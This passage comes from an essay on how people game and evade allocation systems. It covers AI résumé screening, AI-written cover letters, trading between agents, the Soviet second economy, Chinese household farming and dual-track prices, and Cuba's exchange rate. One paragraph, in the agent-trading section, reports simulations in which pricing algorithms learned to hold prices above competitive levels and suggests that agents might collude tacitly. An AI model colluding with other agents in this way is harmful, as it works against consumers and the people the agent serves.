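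An applicant may also gain an advantage without intending to. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models produce their own versions. When the same models screened the résumés, most of them tended to choose their own versions over the human ones, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screener's own model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

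This is a little like *blat*, because the advantage depends on a connection unrelated to merit. But *blat* took years of acquaintance, while anyone can use a popular chatbot. The employer can also weaken this connection more easily. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or letting other models vote, reduced the preference by 17 to 63 percent.

### When everyone has an assistant

AI also makes honest applications easier to write, and people send more of them. Applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45 percent in a year, partly because of AI tools, according to a New York Times figure quoted by Fortune (2025). The best evidence on the effects comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace for remote work. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. Employers could not see who had used it.

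Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed 5.8 million bids for jobs on the site over eight months. They compared keywords to measure how closely each letter matched the job description. The button improved the match most for people who had previously written the least tailored letters. After it arrived, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52 percent. The drop came within the first month and also affected letters written without the button, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4 had come out a month before the button, so other tools may have contributed.

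Employers paid more attention to reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs on the site. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22 percent. When anyone can produce a persuasive case, readers look at who is asking, as the adviser did with the Soviet petitions for vehicles. A reputation score is at least based on past work, but newcomers don't have one.

Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or in wages. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate a model of hiring, then simulated a market where written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These figures show what might happen if letters became worthless and nothing replaced them, but real employers had already found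 a partial replacement.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but this didn't get them more interviews because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

For benefits and insurance, the main effect may be on the number of claims and appeals. The health-policy organisation KFF found that people with plans from the American federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44 percent of the appealed denials. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance now draft these appeals. An accurate appeal against a wrong decision isn't gaming, and an insurer that relied on people giving up can't fairly object to it.

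However, tedious forms can also limit demand, as a queue does, when a programme has too few places. They discourage some people from applying, though often not those who need the places least. If AI assistants fill in the forms in seconds, more people compete for the same number of places, and the allocator has to turn people away by other means, such as a longer waiting list, a lottery or stricter rules. A programme that plans for last year's number of applications may be overwhelmed even if every applicant tells the truth.

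### Agents that trade with each other

Assistants might also deal with each other directly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal agents try to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it spends on something its user wants more. The example concerns goods for sale, but agents could also trade hospital appointments or school places that an allocator had assigned.

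Barter is hard for people because each side has to want what the other has. Suppose a hospital gives 100 patients one appointment each, and each patient would prefer one other patient's slot, picked at random. On average, only about one patient can get the preferred slot through a direct swap. About twelve can if agents also find longer chains, in which, for example, Anna takes Boris's slot, Boris takes Clara's and Clara takes Anna's. Soviet tenants exchanged state flats through such chains, but arranging one took brokers and patience. Software could find every chain among the 100 patients almost immediately.

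Trust would be another obstacle, since somebody has to give up a slot first. People who used *blat* solved this through long acquaintance. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses theoretical work where agents read each other's code before acting, which can make it safe to cooperate with a stranger. It also reviews simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cites evidence from Germany's petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Agents might therefore learn to hold back together, as the airport drivers did, without anyone organising it.

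People with better agents would probably do better in these trades. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Even if the hospital had given every patient an equal chance of a good appointment, trading could give an advantage to people who can afford the best assistant. The hospital's records would also no longer match what patients needed, unless the hospital could see the swaps.

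### From one programme to a whole economy

People would probably adapt to a planner for a whole economy at least as fast as they did in these cases. Colombian scores began to bunch within about a year of officials getting the formula, and employers on Freelancer.com discounted tailored letters within a month. How fast people adapt depends on how quickly they can learn a rule and pass on what works, and they would have more reason to learn a rule that governed everything they bought.

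The harm gaming does is harder to predict from single programmes. When tailored cover letters lost their value, thousands of employers separately looked for better ways to judge applicants, which may be why hiring held up. Applicants can also try an employer with a different screener. A single planner would have to notice such a problem and choose the replacement itself.

Researchers who study one programme can check its data against data from the rest of the economy. Camacho and Conover could recognise false scores because they had household surveys that did not affect who received benefits. A planner that used every available dataset to allocate goods would give people a reason to distort all of them, and would have little reliable data left to check against.

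Single programmes also show little about how one person's gaming affects the next. A false poverty score costs the health programme money, but it doesn't force the neighbours to falsify theirs. In a planned industry, when one factory pads its order for steel, another doesn't get its delivery and then has a reason to pad its own orders. None of these cases involves such a chain, or an enterprise that holds back output this year because software will set its target next year. The power stations that make offers to a grid operator's software come closest, but the operator pays them a price instead of giving them a target based on last year's output.

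## Judging whether evasion supports the system or drains it

A factory that orders more than it needs can leave another short, while a swap of surplus materials can help two factories meet their targets. Economists disagreed about whether such private dealings in the Soviet second economy, taken together, kept central planning going or gradually weakened it.

### How evasion can support a plan

Kim and Shida count Richard Ericson, Dieter Cassel and Ulrich Cichy among the economists who expected the second economy to stabilise planning. One reason is that private trade can correct mistakes in allocation. If the plan sends roofing felt to a town with sound roofs, a street price gives people a reason to move it, which official prices do not. Private work can also add output that the state would otherwise lack, such as garden vegetables or evening repairs. Even the managers' loyal corruption,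 in which they break rules to meet the plan, can support planning in this way.

A private market also gives people a reason to keep earning wages. A worker who earns 200 rubles a month but can find only 150 rubles' worth of goods has little reason to earn the last 50. If many workers respond by doing less, factories make fewer goods and even more wages go unspent. Economists call this feedback the supply multiplier. A private market gives workers something to buy with the 50 rubles.

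Kim and Shida mention the objection that Soviet workers could not choose shorter hours, because regulations were heavy and penalties harsh. But workers could still do less during their shifts, as many men in Gaddy's survey did by queueing or doing private jobs. This also weakens the case for private trade, because the side work that gave wages their value drew people away from the jobs that paid those wages.

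Private trade makes it easier for people to spend their money, and some economists add that it absorbs surplus money. Strictly speaking, it only passes the money on, since a seller who receives 50 rubles then has to find something to buy with them. Shida points out that a private market helps only people who can reach it. A lively market in Georgia, for example, was little use to a saver in Siberia. Shida also notes that home-grown food doesn't help people spend their money, because it meets a need without using cash.

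Private supply also had a political effect. Shida, drawing on the economists Horst Brezinski and Michael Alexeev, explains that it raised living standards, so the leadership could keep favouring heavy industry over consumer goods without provoking unrest. On this account, evasion relieves enough discontent for the system to continue. People who thought the Soviet leadership had the wrong priorities would count this against evasion.

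### How evasion can drain a plan

O'Hearn describes private production that used up things the state had paid for. The workshop that made blouses from stolen nylon also wore out the factory's machines without helping to pay for new ones, and it paid no tax. O'Hearn argues that this left the state with less to invest and so reduced later production of consumer goods.

O'Hearn's own evidence is more mixed. One group of entrepreneurs set up workshops under the names of several collective farms and paid the farms 25 to 35 percent of the sales revenue. A factory could also use the extra workers on its payroll as a reserve when it had to rush to finish the plan. A private workshop could therefore cost the state budget money while helping the enterprise that housed it.

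State-made goods can also end up in private sales instead of state shops. Kim and Shida reason that firms prefer to sell privately because they make more profit, and that people with side earnings may spend them in state shops, adding to demand there. Whether side earnings add to demand depends on what people sell. If a gardener sells a neighbour 20 rubles' worth of tomatoes, households as a group have the same amount of cash as before. But if a warehouse worker sells ten stolen units that would have brought in 20 rubles at the counter, the state never receives that money, so households have 20 rubles more to spend in shops with ten fewer units.

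Grossman, and later Treml and Alexeev, also worried that evasion weakened people's belief in the rules. Someone who has to pay a bribe for every scarce purchase has less reason to refuse one at work. Treml and Alexeev thought that the second economy could destabilise the official one once it grew past a certain size. This is plausible but hard to test without knowing that size. People may also have stopped believing in the rules before they began evading them. O'Hearn cites a Soviet newspaper's complaint that state workers no longer cared about the plan and talked only about how much they would earn per bucket or per box. O'Hearn attributes this to workers having no control over the plan and so never thinking of it as theirs.

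### What evasion does to the queue

Alexeev and Stahl (1985), in *The influence of black markets on a queue-rationed centrally planned economy*, analysed an economy where people queue for goods at official prices while a black market operates alongside. Later models build on this work, starting from the fact that people who queue spend time as well as money. If *p* is the official price, *t* the waiting time per unit in hours and *w* the value of an hour to the buyer, the total cost of a unit is *p* + *tw*.

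Take the market from section 1, with 100 units at an official price of 2 rubles. Suppose that pensioners and engineers each account for half the demand, and that an hour is worth half a ruble to a pensioner and 2 rubles to an engineer. Pensioners then want 80 − 10(2 + 0.5*t*) units and engineers want 80 − 10(2 + 2*t*). The queue lengthens until the total matches the supply:

120 − 25*t* = 100,

so *t* is 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. Counting time, a unit costs a pensioner 2.40 rubles and an engineer 3.60. The table shows what different kinds of evasion do to this queue.

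| What people do | Units reaching households | Wait per unit | Full cost to a pensioner | Full cost to an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 100 | 48 min | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Private growers add 10 units | 110 | 24 min | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| Shop staff sell 10 units privately | 100 | 48 min | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Stolen materials make 8 private units instead of 10 official ones | 98 | 53 min | 2.44 | 3.76 |
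| Anyone can queue and resell | 100 | 2 hours | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Ten extra units halve the wait, and both groups benefit. Theft of materials lengthens the wait slightly, because the private workshop in this example makes fewer units from them than the factory would have. Sales by shop staff don't change the wait, because the ten units they take from the queue go to customers who would otherwise have waited for ten units. The state loses 20 rubles of revenue, while the staff collect 36.

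Free resale produces the longest queue, because pensioners queue on behalf of engineers and keep joining until the profit on a unit only just covers the wait. Engineers save 60 kopeks a unit and pensioners pay 60 kopeks more. Resale moves goods to people who value them more, which is worth under 4 rubles in total, but the extra waiting costs about 7. Pensioners would do better if few people had time to queue, because competition would then leave resellers some profit.

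Roberts (1993), in *The J-Curve Is a Gamma-Curve*, adds a shopkeeper who decides how much stock to sell privately. Selling more increases the risk of getting caught and losing the proceeds. In the simplest version of the model, the shopkeeper sells a share of

1/2 − 1/(2*r*)

privately, where *r* is the street price divided by the official price. If the street price is 1.5 times the official price, a sixth of the stock goes out of the back door, and if it is double, a quarter does. The shopkeeper never sells more than half, however wide the gap. This limit comes from the assumed risk of getting caught, so it is less informative than the prediction that wider gaps draw out more goods.

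Roberts also shows how little buyers may gain from low prices if they have to queue. When an hour of leisure is always worth the same, waiting uses up the whole saving. In Poland in 1987, private sellers charged about 22 percent more than state shops. Roberts used these prices to estimate that the end of queueing, after Poland freed its prices in 1990, probably made up for the entire initial fall in real income. But Roberts treats all consumers as identical, so the model can't show whether pensioners gained as much as engineers.

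### Who loses when people can resell

The effect on poor people depends partly on how the planner hands out the goods. *Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah, 1987) compares four systems for distributing a scarce good. Poor people do best when everyone gets an equal ration and may resell it. Rations that people can't resell come next, followed by a queue without resale, and then a free market. Rich people do best in the free market if they own more of the scarce supply than they consume.

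People who can't afford to use their whole ration can still profit from the rest if they can resell it. Suppose 100 people share 100 units at an official price of 2 rubles a unit, and half of them can afford only half a unit each. If officials ban resale, the other 50 can buy 1.5 units each. If officials allow it, everyone claims a full unit. At a street price of 3 rubles a unit, a poor person who sells half a unit makes half a ruble and still consumes the other half. A richer person who wants 1.5 units has to buy the last half unit on the street, and pays half a ruble more than under the ban.

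So a ban on resale can protect people in the middle, but Sah warns that it may hurt the poor. People who want much more than 1.5 units may also gain from resale, because it lets them buy what they want. Sah's argument is good for sugar but weaker for medicine, since a patient who sells a prescription may gain cash but lose health. It also assumes that the poor can afford their full ration before they resell part of it.

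Polterovich (1993), in *Rationing, Queues, and Black Markets*, compared rations and queues with a market. Some people with low incomes lose when the economy moves to a market, and they lose more if there was a black market before. If the final market is the same in both cases, this group must have been better off with the black market than without it. This fits Sah's result for rations, but the pensioners in the queue example did worse with resale. The difference may depend on what else people could do with their time. Queueing to resell provides income for someone with spare hours and no other way to earn, but only if not too many others join the queue.

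Queues can also direct cheap goods to the poor without anyone checking incomes. Alexeev and Leitzel (1999), in *Income Distribution and Price Controls*, proposed using them this way during the post-communist transition, when governments had trouble measuring living standards. State shops would keep selling basic goods at fixed prices alongside free markets. People with more money than time would tend to buy in the free market and leave the queue to others. In the table, this sorting happens when private growers add 10 units, since a unit then costs pensioners 2.20 rubles and engineers 2.80. But if resellers can empty the state shop, both groups pay 3 rubles and waiting time uses up the subsidy. A planner who wants a queue to help the poor therefore has reason to welcome private growers and limit resale.

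### Evasion that postpones reform

Evasion that helps a plan this year may also preserve the fault that made the evasion necessary. Shida also makes this argument, again drawing on Brezinski and Alexeev. If the plan misallocates materials and managers correct the mistake among themselves, production continues and the planner has no need to change anything. Suppose the plan sends a tractor factory too few bearings every year and a *tolkach* finds the rest. The official results show that the factory met its target with the bearings it was allotted, so next year's allotment is likely to be the same.

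Stopping the side deals to expose the mistake can do more harm than leaving them alone. Suppose the economy loses 20 units a year to the mistake and side deals recover 15 of them. If the planner suppresses the deals and then takes two years to correct the plan, the economy loses an extra 30 units. It then gains 5 units a year compared with leaving the deals alone, so it takes another six years to break even. If the correction takes five years, the extra loss is 75 units and breaking even takes another 15 years. Suppression makes more sense when the deals recover only a small part of the loss and the planner is ready to correct the plan.

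Visible failure might also lead a government to tighten control instead of reforming. O'Hearn lists Soviet campaigns against private trade under Lenin, in 1932, in 1960 and in 1974, when the government created volunteer guards. Officials blamed the traders and mostly left alone the planning that gave them customers. The argument that evasion delays reform is strongest for small, steady corrections that never appear in any report, because planners can't fix mistakes they don't know about.

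### Shortages and private trade in fifteen republics

Kim and Shida tested whether the second economy relieved or worsened shortages, using data on all 15 Soviet republics from 1965 to 1989. They measured the second economy by what households paid to other citizens, including repayments of private loans, as a share of each republic's net output. They measured shortages by dividing households' disposable money income by the stock of goods in state and cooperative shops, so the measure rises when people have more money or the shops have fewer goods.

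Across the whole dataset, shortage and private trade are negatively correlated (−0.55). Central Asia, for example, had a large second economy but relatively mild shortages. Kim and Shida therefore compared each republic with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as climate, and controlled for income, growth and other factors. Within a republic, more shortage went with more private trade.

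To separate cause from effect, they used instruments, factors that should affect one of the two measures without directly affecting the other. They used population density and industry's share of output as instruments for shortages. For the second economy, they used the share of official trade in output and the pay gap between state employees and collective farmers. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in shortages increases the second economy by 1.75 percent, and that a 10 percent rise in the second economy increases shortages by 4.39 percent. They concluded that the two formed a vicious circle that made central planning hard to sustain.

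Kim and Shida don't calculate how strong the circle is, but their estimates allow it. Suppose that a bad harvest raises shortages by 10 percent. The second economy then grows by 1.75 percent, which raises shortages by a further 0.77 percent. The next round adds only 0.06 percent. The effects multiply to

0.175 × 0.439 ≈ 0.08,

and the total rise is 10/(1 − 0.077), or about 10.8 percent. The circle enlarges the original shock by 8 percent and then stops. Even at the top of the margin of error for both estimates, the product is only 0.27 and the enlargement 38 percent. When Kim and Shida estimated both effects together, the enlargement was about 6 percent. An earlier set of estimates, which Shida presented with partly different instruments, implies about 20 percent. A circle this weak could have made the Soviet Union's problems somewhat worse, but it could not have brought down the planning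 system by itself.

A separate set of estimates allows for delays and casts doubt on the direction of the effect. In these, a 10 percent rise in the second economy increases shortages by 2.18 percent in the same year but reduces them by 3.64 percent the year after. Shortages also persist, with 89 percent of any change carrying over to the next year. If the second economy grows by 10 percent and stays at its new size, shortages are 2.2 percent higher in the first year, 0.5 percent higher in the second and 1 percent lower in the third. In the long run the effect is

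(0.218 − 0.364)/(1 − 0.891) ≈ −1.3,

so shortages end up about 13 percent lower. This would make the second economy a stabiliser after a bad first year or two, perhaps because private producers need time to expand.

The long-run figure is very imprecise. A persistence of 95 percent, which is within the margin of error, would more than double it, and Kim and Shida don't report whether the combined effect of the two years differs reliably from zero. They regard these estimates as supporting their main result, and the first-year estimate does support it. But testing a theory about whether planning could survive in the long run requires the long-run effect, and the best estimate of that effect has the opposite sign from what a vicious circle would produce.

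Kim and Shida also estimated the effects separately by region. The last column multiplies them, as above.

| Region | Effect of shortages on the second economy | Effect of the second economy on shortages | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova | 2.23 | 1.09 | 2.43 |
| Baltic republics | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Caucasus | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Central Asia | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

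A product above 1 means each round is larger than the one before. If these figures were right, a 1 percent rise in shortages in Russia would add about 85 percent in the fifth round alone. No such growth happened, and in Shida's household budgets the share of Russian spending that went to private sellers fell between 1969 and 1988. The margins of error are also wide, from about 0.7 to 3.8 for the first figure in the Russian row and 0.5 to 1.6 for the second. This version also controls for differences between regions but not between republics, so lasting differences between, say, Russia and Moldova can distort it. Kim and Shida use the regional result to explain why Russians supported a move to a market economy, but the estimates are too weak to support that explanation.

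The instruments are also a problem. Population density should affect the second economy only through shortages, yet in three of the four equations where Kim and Shida test it, density is linked to the second economy even after they control for shortages. A denser population may make it easier to find a private seller. They also write that a larger industrial share increases shortages, but in their tables it reduces them. Their statistical checks found no fault with the instruments, but mainly test whether the instruments give consistent results.

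The measures may also exaggerate the link. When shortages push the street price from 3 rubles to 4, spending on 20 resold units rises from 60 to 80 rubles, although no more goods change hands. Shop stocks include goods nobody wants, so a shop full of unsaleable coats appears well supplied. O'Hearn puts such goods at 4.2 billion rubles in April 1975. And the measure of the second economy combines farmers' legal sales with resale and stolen goods, although the queue example suggests they have opposite effects.

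In *Shortages and the informal economy in the Soviet republics, 1965–89*, the published version of the study, Kim and Shida (2017) again conclude that shortages and the informal economy reinforced each other and that planning was difficult to sustain. The figures here come from the 2014 working paper and may differ from the published ones. Kim (2003) had earlier found that the second economy's share of household spending did not grow between 1969 and 1990, and concluded that it did not account for the Soviet collapse. That finding is compatible with a weak vicious circle but not an explosive one.

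### Tests for a particular case

Since the average effect is uncertain and combines different activities, someone judging a particular programme will learn more by looking at each activity separately, and above all at whether it adds to supply or diverts it. The Soviet state bank came close to testing this when its officials made random visits to state repair and service shops. Workers did all their jobs officially while the inspectors watched, and receipts on those days were 1.5 to 2 times as high as usual. So between a third and a half of the work that could have gone through the till normally did not.

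Customers probably got their televisions repaired either way, so the state had lost revenue and the use of its tools, but few repairs had gone undone. A single day is also weak evidence of what would happen under permanent inspection. Workers who saw side earnings as part of their pay might have worked more slowly or left.

An allocator could run a longer version by fully enforcing its rules in a random sample of districts for several months. If private repairs fall by 100 and official repairs rise by 90, 90 percent of the private work was diverted from official repair and 10 percent was extra. If official repairs rise by only 20, most of the private work was extra, and stopping it everywhere would leave many people with broken televisions. An AI planner that already tracks both kinds of work could make this comparison with little extra work, provided the private repairers haven't learned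 to hide from it.

A judge also needs to know who gets less because of the evasion. Total supply doesn't show this. In the queue example, free resale left it at 100 units while pensioners' costs rose by a quarter. It is better to track people who have no side income or useful contacts and never buy privately. If they wait longer while total supply holds steady, other people are getting goods at their expense. If their wait shortens as private sales grow, the private market is probably drawing richer buyers out of the queue, as Alexeev and Leitzel hoped. With rations, the judge should check whether poor people are voluntarily selling part of their allotment, because a ban would then take income from them.

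It also matters whether an activity is growing faster than the official sector. The comparison should use quantities, or at least constant prices, because a rising street price can make private trade appear to grow when it hasn't. It should also measure each activity separately. The Soviet second economy's share of household spending did not rise, but Kim and Shida report that illegal production and rent-seeking within it tended to increase during Gorbachev's reforms. Families were also relying less on home-grown food. A planner who watched only the total could have missed a shift from activities that added supply to ones that diverted it.

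## Using evasion as a signal for correcting the plan

A planner who finds people paying 3 rubles for a good with an official price of 2 can punish them, ignore them or change the plan. These trades help correct the plan only if the planner can tell from them what is wrong and then acts on it. The planner must interpret the street price carefully, because it depends on how hard the police are looking for illegal trades as well as on how scarce the good is.

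### What a street price measures

Suppose a private shoemaker can make a pair of shoes for 10 rubles. There is a one-in-five chance that inspectors will catch the shoemaker, who then loses the sale and pays a fine of 15. To break even on average, the shoemaker has to charge a price *p* such that

0.8*p* − 0.2 × 15 = 10,

so *p* is 16.25. If the trade were legal, competing shoemakers would charge 10. The other 6.25 reflects policing and not scarcity.

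The table shows what happens as inspectors get better at catching sellers. It assumes that buyers want 300 − 10*p* pairs.

| Chance of getting caught | Street price | Part due to policing | Pairs sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 in 5 | 16.25 | 6.25 | 138 |
| 1 in 3 | 22.50 | 12.50 | 75 |
| 2 in 5 | 26.67 | 16.67 | 33 |
| 4 in 9 | 30.00 | 20.00 | 0 |

The cost of leather and the demand for shoes are the same in every row, but a planner who looked only at the price would think shoes were becoming far scarcer. Harsher enforcement makes the price an unreliable measure of scarcity well before it ends the trade.

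A planner that knows how often inspectors catch sellers can reverse the calculation. It takes 80 percent of a price of 16.25, which is 13, and subtracts the average fine of 3 to recover the cost of 10. But sellers set prices by the risk they believe they face. If they wrongly think the chance of being caught is one in three, they charge 22.50, and a planner that corrects for the true risk will estimate their cost at 15 instead of 10. Comparing two towns with similar policing is safer. If shoes sell for 16.25 in one and 20 in the other, the same correction gives costs of 10 and 13, so something other than policing is making shoes more expensive in the second town.

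Street prices can also mislead when sellers only pass on state goods. In the market from section 1, 100 units would clear at 3 rubles. Suppose the shop sells 80 of them at the official price of 2, to people picked at random who keep them, and the staff sell the other 20 privately. People want 120 units at the official price, so a third of the demand is still unmet, and the street price has to satisfy

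(160 − 20*p*)/3 = 20,

which makes it 5. A planner who copied that price into the shops would find that people wanted only 60 units, leaving 40 on the shelves. The street price was right that 2 was too low but badly wrong about how much. It would be better to raise the official price in small steps and stop when the private trade fades.

Resale can show where the plan sent goods to the wrong people. If families in one district keep selling their heating-oil coupons to families in another, the second district probably needs a bigger allotment. But it may just be richer, so the planner should check how warm the homes are before moving any oil.

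### Household farming in China

A workaround can be more informative than a price, because it may be a method the planners never considered or had ruled out. In the 1970s most Chinese villagers farmed in production teams of a few dozen households, and the Communist Party forbade the teams to divide their land. Some teams divided it anyway under illicit household contracts, in which each family farmed its own plot, delivered its part of the team's grain quota and kept the rest.

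Ma (2022) notes in *Grassroots and Local Initiatives Versus the Architect's Design* that villages in Anhui province had already used such contracts widely during the famine of the early 1960s. The earliest reported case after Mao's death in September 1976 was in a village on Hainan island that winter.

Anhui became the centre of the practice again in 1978, during a severe drought. The province's party secretary, Wan Li, let teams lend families any land that the collective could not cultivate, free of grain tax and quotas. Meng (2024), in *Introduction of the Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China*, describes how officials in one district went beyond this permission. When the district secretary asked villagers how to carry out the policy, one suggested doing what they had done in 1961. The district contracted land to households, and its grain output doubled in 1979.

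Xiaogang was the poorest team in its commune. The county was officially trying out contracts with small groups of families, and Xiaogang had split into four groups and then eight, with little effect. In late 1978 its 20 households secretly divided their land, about 34 hectares, without permission. They signed a pact with fingerprints and seals, promising to deliver the state's grain and to ask the state for neither money nor food. They also agreed that if the authorities jailed or killed the team's leaders, the other villagers would raise the leaders' children to the age of 18.

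Somebody told the commune's party secretary, who withheld seed and fertiliser and reported the team to the county. The county secretary, Chen Tingyuan, told him to let the team continue quietly. Chen reasoned that even if this was capitalism, one team out of more than 3,000 could not do much harm. He changed his mind when neighbouring teams began copying Xiaogang, but he also passed a report on its results to Wan. The prefecture, the level above the county, allowed the village to continue for three years, and Wan extended this to five.

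Xiaogang harvested about 66 tonnes of grain in 1979, as much as in the five years from 1966 to 1970 combined, and sold the state about seven times its quota. Some of the increase may reflect underreporting in earlier years, because a team living on relief grain has a reason to understate its harvest.

National rules changed more slowly. In September 1979 the party still banned dividing the land, with a few exceptions such as isolated mountain households. Deng Xiaoping, by then the most powerful leader, praised Anhui's results in May 1980, and in a document that September the party accepted household contracts in poor areas. It declared the contracts socialist in its first document of 1982. By the end of 1983 the contracts covered more than 95 percent of teams.

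Unger's *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour* suggests that the end of collective farming in China was mostly ordered from above, rather than forced on the government by farmers across the country breaking the rules. In 1983 Unger interviewed 28 emigrants in Hong Kong who had just visited their home villages, spread over 11 provinces. In 24 of the villages, officials far above the village had alone decided to abandon collective farming. Only two villages had made the decision themselves, and one of those expected the order to come soon anyway. About three-quarters of households favoured the change. Many of those who worried about it were families with weak or elderly members, who had been given lighter work by the production team.

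A sample of 28 is small, but it is consistent with how quickly the change happened. A few villages found that household farming worked for them, and officials then imposed it nearly everywhere, including on people who had reasons to prefer team farming. An AI planner could make the same mistake faster. A workaround shows what suits the people who chose it, and other people may have different needs.

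The national harvest doesn't show how good the method was either. Grain output rose 27 percent between 1978 and 1983, but Ma's figures show that fertiliser use rose almost 90 percent over the same years. Unger adds that the government began paying more for crops in 1979, and credits these prices with much of the rise in villagers' incomes up to 1982. Meng reports more helpful comparisons for 1980. Output stayed flat where teams farmed as before, but rose 10 to 20 percent where they contracted with groups and 30 to 50 percent where they contracted with households. However, poor areas adopted household contracts first, and they may have had the most room to improve.

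### Dual-track prices

Chinese factories also traded outside the plan. From 1984 the government let them sell output above their quotas at up to 20 percent more than the plan price, and early in 1985 it removed that ceiling. Factories still had to deliver their quotas at the plan price, so many goods had two legal prices.

Most price reforms hurt somebody, usually the people who had been buying cheaply. Lau, Qian and Roland (1997), in *Reform Without Losers*, argue that the dual-track system could avoid this. Because the state keeps enforcing the old plan, people still receive what it promised them at the old price, which acts as a hidden payment compensating them for the reform. The free market then adds further gains.

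In the market from section 1, suppose that 100 units go to people entitled to buy them at 2 rubles. If the factory can make more at a cost of 2.50 each and sell them freely, competition brings the free price to 2.50. At that price people want 110 units, so the factory makes 10 extra. Entitled buyers still pay 2, and any who value the good at less than 2.50 can sell it and keep the difference. Other buyers can now get a unit legally.

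The result depends on enforcing the plan, as Lau and his co-authors stress. If the factory diverts 20 of the planned units to the free market, it gains 10 rubles and the people entitled to those units lose 10. The argument also measures losses against what the official plan gave people, so it doesn't count lost illegal income. Someone who had been reselling units illegally at 3 rubles earns 50 kopecks less on each once the free price is 2.50. Most governments would not mind, but resellers with powerful friends might be able to block the reform.

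Critics doubt that the gains went to the right people. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, argues that the two prices created a class of people who grew rich by buying in the state sector and selling on the market, and traces much of China's present inequality to them. Lau and colleagues' argument also relies on such resale, so the disagreement is partly about who held the entitlements. A factory worker who can resell a cheap unit gets the compensation, but if an official decides each month who may buy steel at the plan price, the official can sell that decision.

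The dual-track system's promise of no losers also holds only while the old plan stays in place. *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System* models a government that later raises the plan price and cuts the plan quantity. In the model, when people can resell goods, these changes hurt state employees and benefit others. China mostly delayed such changes while the free market grew. Between 1981 and 1989, planned coal deliveries rose from 329 million to 427 million tons, while coal outside the plan rose from 293 million to 628 million tons.

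The system also made prices easier for a planner to interpret, because a legal seller doesn't charge for the risk of arrest. In the shoe example, the price would fall from 16.25 to 10, and the planner could use it directly.

### Fence-breaking in Vietnam and after-hours work in Hungary

Vietnamese managers called their unplanned dealings "fence-breaking". At the end of the 1970s, food was short and the state could not supply its factories. Ho Chi Minh City's own food company bought rice in the Mekong delta at several times the official price. The city's party secretary, Vo Van Kiet, backed the purchases and is said to have promised to bring the company's managers food if they went to prison.

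In January 1981 a government decree gave state enterprises three plans. The first covered goods made with state inputs and delivered to the state, the second covered goods made with inputs the enterprises had found themselves, and the third covered minor products they could sell freely. The decree legalised much fence-breaking, but the government was also trying to regain control of the trade, since enterprises now had to fit their side deals into a plan their superiors could see.

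Reform then took most of the decade. Fforde (1997), in *Doi Moi Ten Years After 1986 Congress*, writes that the leadership had no coherent strategy it could carry out at will, and that the decree ending collective farming came only in 1988. Historians still disagree about how far farmers' quiet resistance forced this decision and how far it resulted from struggles among the leaders.

Hungary legalised part of its second economy more deliberately. Economists there had written openly about it since the late 1970s, and many officials already accepted private plots and evening repairs. From 1982 workers could form a partnership, sign a contract with their own employer and use its machines after hours. More than 200,000 people had joined these partnerships by the mid-1980s.

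The partnerships paid far more per hour than the ordinary shift, and members often worked faster in them. The planners could see from this that ordinary wages were too low to get people's full effort. But the higher pay also gave workers a reason to save their effort for the evening, so the difference in output overstated what higher pay alone would achieve. Managers also used the partnerships to keep good workers. The state limited wages, but payments to a partnership counted as a business cost, so managers could pay these workers more without breaking the limit. Legalising one kind of evasion had created a legal way around another rule, and a planner who understood this could have reconsidered the wage limit.

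### Cuba's exchange rate

Cuba's government, like anyone else, can look up the street price of the dollar. The independent news site elTOQUE publishes a daily rate, which it calculates from offers on social media. For years this rate has been far above most official rates.

Listings are easier to fake than completed sales. elTOQUE, which publishes the rate, reports in *Why the Dollar and the Euro Rise & Fall* that more than 2,000 social media accounts began a coordinated campaign in May 2024, urging people to post false offers to disrupt its calculation. The dollar had climbed to nearly 400 pesos and then fell below 300. elTOQUE attributes the climb partly to people buying dollars because others were buying them. So the published rate was distorted in at least two ways that had little to do with how many dollars Cuba needed for imports.

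The dispute grew in November 2025. Cubadebate's *La operación El Toque* (2025), an article on a state news site, accused elTOQUE of using speculation to push down people's incomes, and claimed that no real economic event explained the rate's movements. Reuters reported that state media called the tracker "financial terrorism". The government also pointed to documents showing that elTOQUE had received American funding. The funding may be a reason to check elTOQUE's figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

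The government then made roughly the change one would have inferred from the street price. The central bank promised an official exchange market while it was attacking elTOQUE, and in late 2025 it introduced a floating rate for individuals and private businesses. It kept two much lower fixed rates, 24 pesos for essential state spending and 120 for sectors such as tourism. The table uses figures from 14ymedio's *El dólar acelera su carrera imparable y alcanza los 900 pesos* (2026).

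| Date | Official floating rate, pesos per dollar | Street rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 410 | 440 | 7% |
| Around September 2026 | 664 | 700 | 5% |
| 2 November 2026 | 768 | 900 | 17% |

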